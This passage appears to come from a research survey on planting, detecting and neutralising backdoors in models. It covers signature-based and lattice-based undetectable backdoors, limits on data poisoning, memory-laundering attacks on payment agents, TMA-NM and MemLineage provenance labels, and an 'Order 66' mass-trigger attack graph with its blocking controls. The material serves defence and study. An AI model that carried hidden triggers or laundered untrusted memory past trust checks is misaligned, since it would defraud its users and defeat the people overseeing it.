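A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. "Black-box" and "white-box" here describe the tester, not the attacker. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read the answers, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

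The black-box construction works on any classifier. The dishonest engineer adds a small circuit to the network that checks digital signatures. The circuit reads part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest, such as the least significant digits of the numbers, as a possible signature $z$:

$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

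Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so they get the original classifier's output. An accomplice with the private key can sign any message and replace $z$ with the signature.

The proof shows that anyone who finds an input on which the two models differ has forged a signature, because they have found a valid one without the private key. So if signatures can't be forged, nobody can find such an input by testing. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Having past triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

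This is bad news for a company that can only query a supplier's model over the internet. A company that holds the weights is better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone inspecting the weights could easily discover it.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a simple classifier built on random Fourier features:

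$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$. The program draws the values $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random at the start and never changes them. The dishonest engineer uses the right program and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. An efficient test that could distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

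The attacker adds the same secret key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key. The signature-based backdoor does not have this weakness.

The white-box result also exposes a gap in build provenance. A record with the hashes of the data and the training script would not reveal the tampering, because the engineer changed only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. At the manufacturer, the build service could generate them instead of leaving this to the engineer, but this does not help if the engineer also chooses the training method.

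Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, using one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and gradient descent (the usual training method) never changes it. However, an owner who fine-tuned such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

### From classifiers to language models

The white-box proofs do not cover language models, which have many layers and train nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers could survive that much training.

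Two later constructions apply to language models. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even with access to the model's weights, no efficient tester can find an input that triggers their backdoor. But according to Eggen and colleagues, this falls short of white-box undetectability, because a tester might still recognise that the model contains something unusual.

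Kalavasis and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors can exist in a wide class of networks, including language models, but they don't demonstrate one on a real model. Their construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this technique "a heavy cryptographic hammer", and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues consider it impractical in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

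Choudhary and colleagues did build theirs, in image classifiers that include vision transformers. Their proof relies on the difficulty of telling apart two sources of random data:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta vv^{\top})$$

The first source is pure noise, while the second varies slightly more along a secret direction $v$ that involves only a few coordinates. The attack adds such a pattern to the last layers of the classifier and covers it with ordinary noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

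The proof compares the altered model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the weights in such a copy. A manufacturer that kept the original file would see at once that the weights had changed. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the expected score might notice.

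Eggen and colleagues avoid the noisy copy by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes of image. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture but do not prove that nobody can detect the change in practice, and they assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison. Both teams worked on image classifiers, so their results do not show that an undetectable backdoor can make an agent produce a chosen tool call.

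### What a supplier of training data cannot do

These constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers. A contractor who only supplies training examples has less power, and Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on that power in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

Let $V$ be the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels a set of examples $S$ according to $V$, and the company trains on them. Define a new classifier that reports whether the trained model misbehaves on an input $x$:

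$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on almost every input, so training has learned the secret rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule in this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

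Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. The hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models told new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and defenders recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both the models and the defenders scored about 50%, no better than chance. The models had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule.

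The defender in this theorem already has labelled triggers, which are usually the hardest thing to obtain. Kaneko also tried labels from an existing trigger-search method. These were good enough for triggers that combined up to eight strings, although they generally required more examples. They often failed for triggers that combined ten strings.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the random numbers or designs the training inputs around a secret key. It therefore applies to a contractor who poisons the labels, but not to the engineer who produces the final weights.

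### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If nobody can detect a backdoor, it may still be possible to make it useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take their inspiration from functions whose value at one point follows from their values at random points. A linear function is the simplest example:

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Suppose a model computes $f$ correctly except on a few triggers. To find $f(x)$, the owner picks a random $r$, queries the model on $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain a trigger, even if $x$ does. The owner does not need to have the weights or know what the trigger is.

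The method's strength is that it depends on the structure of the true answers, which the attacker cannot change. But it cannot be used for the many tasks whose answers lack that structure. For example, no equation connects the paper mill's account number with those of other, randomly chosen suppliers.

An earlier proposal in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make a change larger than the noise. The method suits images better than payments, because even a small change to an account number turns it into someone else's.

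### Trust labels that survive a rewrite

The payment agent therefore needs protection that works even if the model is compromised. One approach is to restrict which memory entries can justify an action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* presents a formal argument about how to do this and a system called TMA-NM.

The argument concerns laundering, which hides the untrusted origin of a piece of text. An attacker can do this in three ways:

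- The agent reads an email about the mill's change of banks and rewrites it as a note of its own.
- A trusted tool, such as the company's document search, returns the text of the email.
- The attacker plants several untrusted items that agree with each other, so that the claim looks well supported.

Let $D(x)$ be the authority that a defence gives to a memory item $x$, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent-written to trusted. The defence is malleable if some sequence of laundering steps $\tau$ raises that authority without approval from a trusted source or the user:

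$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x) \quad \text{for some } x \text{ and } \tau$$

In TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels each item when the agent stores it. The label depends on the channel the item came through, not on what the text says. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. The agent can send money to an account number from such text only if two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user approves that exact payment. Each approval works once and covers one tool, recipient and amount.

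The paper states three theorems about a small formal model of an agent's memory. The model has three slots for items, allows at most two sessions, and requires two confirming sources. A program called TLC examines every state the model can reach.

| Theorem | Claim | Result of the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | A defence is unsafe if it decides from an item's content, or from a lineage link that a rewrite can change | An attack in three steps: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it |
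| T2 | Labelling the origin at the time of writing is necessary in this model | An attack succeeds when the labelling is off |
| T3 | Origin labels with the confirmation rule are sufficient | No attack in any of the 3,270 reachable states |

T2 shows that this design fails without its labels, but not that every design needs them. T3 exhaustively checks only a very small memory. To extend the result, the paper identifies a condition that guarantees safety and uses TLC to check that no single step can violate that condition. A hand-written argument then shows that the result doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. There is not yet a complete machine-checked proof for memories of any size.

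### The dispute over lineage

T1 seems to contradict MemLineage, the system that signs memory entries and tracks which earlier entries each one came from. Ouyang and Hou have a theorem of their own. Suppose a chain of entries $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k$ starts from an untrusted source. In their numbering, a level of 2 or more means untrusted, and the theorem is:

$$\text{trust}(p_0) \ge 2 \;\text{ and }\; w(p_i, p_{i+1}) > \tau \text{ for every link} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{trust}(p_k) \ge 2$$

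In this formula, $\tau$ is the threshold for a strong link, not a laundering step. The proof goes link by link. Each strong link passes on a level of at least 2, so the last entry's level is also at least 2.

The two theorems are compatible because the attack in T1 breaks the condition that MemLineage's theorem depends on. The attack weakens a link until it falls below the threshold. If no strong link remains, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted by default, a risk that Ouyang and Hou acknowledge.

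T1 is also less damaging to lineage than it first appears. MemLineage's simplest method gives every link full weight, so a paraphrase cannot weaken the links. TMA-NM also needs much the same information as lineage does. In its formal model, paraphrasing edits an item in place, so the item keeps its origin label. But a real agent stores its summary as a new entry, so the harness has to know what the agent had read in order to copy the label across. The TMA-NM paper accepts that a lineage system with unforgeable origin labels would be safe, and counts such a system as a version of TMA-NM.

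Its benchmark compares five approaches on eight models from six companies:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed but legitimate actions that went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content for trust | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Controls that assume a clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
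| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The drawback of TMA-NM, shown in the last column, is that the user has to approve legitimate actions that rely on unconfirmed outside information. An accounts department should probably already require such approval before using a supplier's new bank details.

The 68% for content scoring is the same as with no defence. The paper uses its own simplified versions of the rival defences. Its version of MemLineage trusts an item by default when it finds no strong link, so the 47% applies only to that setting. TMA-NM's zero comes from 192 trials of each kind of attack, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. But its gate is a fixed rule and the benchmark supplied correct labels, so the zero mostly confirms that the code follows the rule.

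A trial with Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 undefended runs and in none of 96 runs with TMA-NM. The defence worked because the monitor kept its labels in a separate record that Mem0's rewriting did not change.

### Who controls the labels

Every guarantee in the paper depends on the monitor labelling each item's origin correctly. Some insiders can change those labels, unlike outsiders who send emails.

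The server administrator can alter the monitor so that it labels an email as an entry from the supplier register. The developer who maintains the list of trusted tools can add one that returns whatever they choose. A database administrator can change the labels if they are stored without protection in the same database as the entries. TMA-NM logs its decisions in a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. As with MemLineage's log, only an outside copy would reveal that an administrator had rebuilt the whole chain.

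The head of supplier records needs none of these powers to get a false account number past TMA-NM, and could get one past MemLineage too. TMA-NM's decision rule checks whether the payment relies on any untrusted items. Here it relies on none, so the rule allows the payment without requiring a second source.

The paper does test dishonest sources, but only where they vouch for an attacker's number. One dishonest source never got a payment through. Two independent ones did in 67% of trials, and requiring three confirmations stopped them. Two sources that drew on the same system also succeeded in 67% of trials when the monitor counted them separately, but in none when it counted them as one. The manufacturer could apply this protection to the head of supplier records by requiring a second source for every change of bank details, whatever its origin.

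### Which controls close every path

TMA-NM's theorems concern a single agent's memory. Matsuoka studies a mass attack in which many agents carry the same dormant rule, a later message activates it, and the agents delete everything they can reach. The paper calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own generals. The attack could arrive through the model, the memory or the configuration, and Matsuoka works out which controls would stop it.

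Because nobody has recorded such an attack, Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step separately. Level A is for controlled experiments, Level B for weaknesses in unmodified products, Level C for confirmed incidents, and Level D for claims about a capability or motive without a supporting observation. Level B includes a flaw that let a crafted email extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed with no known attack on customers. The altered Amazon Q extension is at Level C.

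The grades for individual steps cannot be combined into a grade for the whole attack. Even if every step had Level C evidence from a different incident, the whole attack would not reach Level C until someone observed it from start to finish.

The attack graph has ten conditions, each either true or false:

| Symbol | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| $I$ | A malicious rule is present |
| $D$ | The rule survives until the attacker needs it |
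| $T$ | Something triggers it |
| $A$ | The harness lets the agent take the harmful action |
| $W$ | A valuable target is within reach of that action |
| $U$ | Containment and recovery fail |
| $R_I$ | A compromised release carries the rule to many agents |
| $R_S$ | Attackers put the rule into many agents' memory or settings after release |
| $R_T$ | The trigger reaches many agents |
| $R_P$ | Agents pass the attack on to one another |

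Every version of the attack needs the first six conditions, which form a core $C$. There are then three ways to reach enough agents:

$$(C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T) \;\vee\; (C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T) \;\vee\; (C \wedge R_P)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". A set of controls is complete if it makes at least one condition false on every path. Matsuoka proves that the minimal complete sets are any single condition from the core, the pair $\{R_T, R_P\}$, and the trio $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$. Blocking $R_T$ closes the first two paths, and blocking $R_P$ closes the third. If $R_T$ is not blocked, closing the first two paths requires blocking both $R_I$ and $R_S$.

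A perfect scan of every released model would make $R_I$ false, but attackers could still put the rule into the agents' memory. A filter that kept every trigger out of incoming messages would make $R_T$ false, but agents could still infect each other. Real scanners and filters miss some attacks, so they do not make either condition false.

An insider who targets one payment agent doesn't need to reach a large population, so the defender has only the core conditions left to block. Preventing $I$, $D$ or $T$ requires someone to recognise a malicious rule or trigger. Ordinary access controls can block $A$ and $W$, and protected backups can prevent $U$. For example, the bank's approval limit makes $A$ false for large transfers, whatever the model, memory or prompt contains.

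That holds only if every route to the action passes through the check. A server administrator who can send transfers through a second connection with a higher limit can bypass the check. Strict external checks can also interfere with useful work. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantee in place.

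An insider's single edit may also spread to agents that the insider cannot touch. Suppose there are two groups of agents. Each compromised agent in the first group infects $a$ others in its own group and $b$ in the second, on average, and each one in the second infects $c$ in the first and $d$ in its own. If $a$ and $d$ are both below 1, neither group can sustain the spread alone, but together they can if:

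$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

With Matsuoka's invented values of $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.40$, $c = 0.55$ and $d = 0.45$, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the attack keeps growing. Testing each group separately would have made both look safe.

### Where the proofs stop

The undetectability theorems show that a skilled trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, not that anyone has. They don't cover backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, which a scanner may well find. They also describe what happens as models grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out how large a particular network must be before detection becomes hopeless. For the networks with one hidden layer, Eggen and colleagues note that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

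Proofs about a design also do not show that its software is correct. TMA-NM reports checks of the monitor's code on 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming sources. The checks do not cover the operating system, the database or the accounts of the people who maintain them.

Even a correct monitor must be able to trace an account number to the memory entry it came from. This is easy if the agent copies the whole number, but the monitor may fail to trace a number that the agent pieced together from fragments in several entries. One of the paper's experiments traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the values.

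Finally, TMA-NM's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not what it tells people. The agent may still repeat a false memory to a clerk, with a label showing where it came from. If the clerk overlooks the label and types the new account number into a payment request, the monitor treats the number as coming from a trusted user and lets the payment through.
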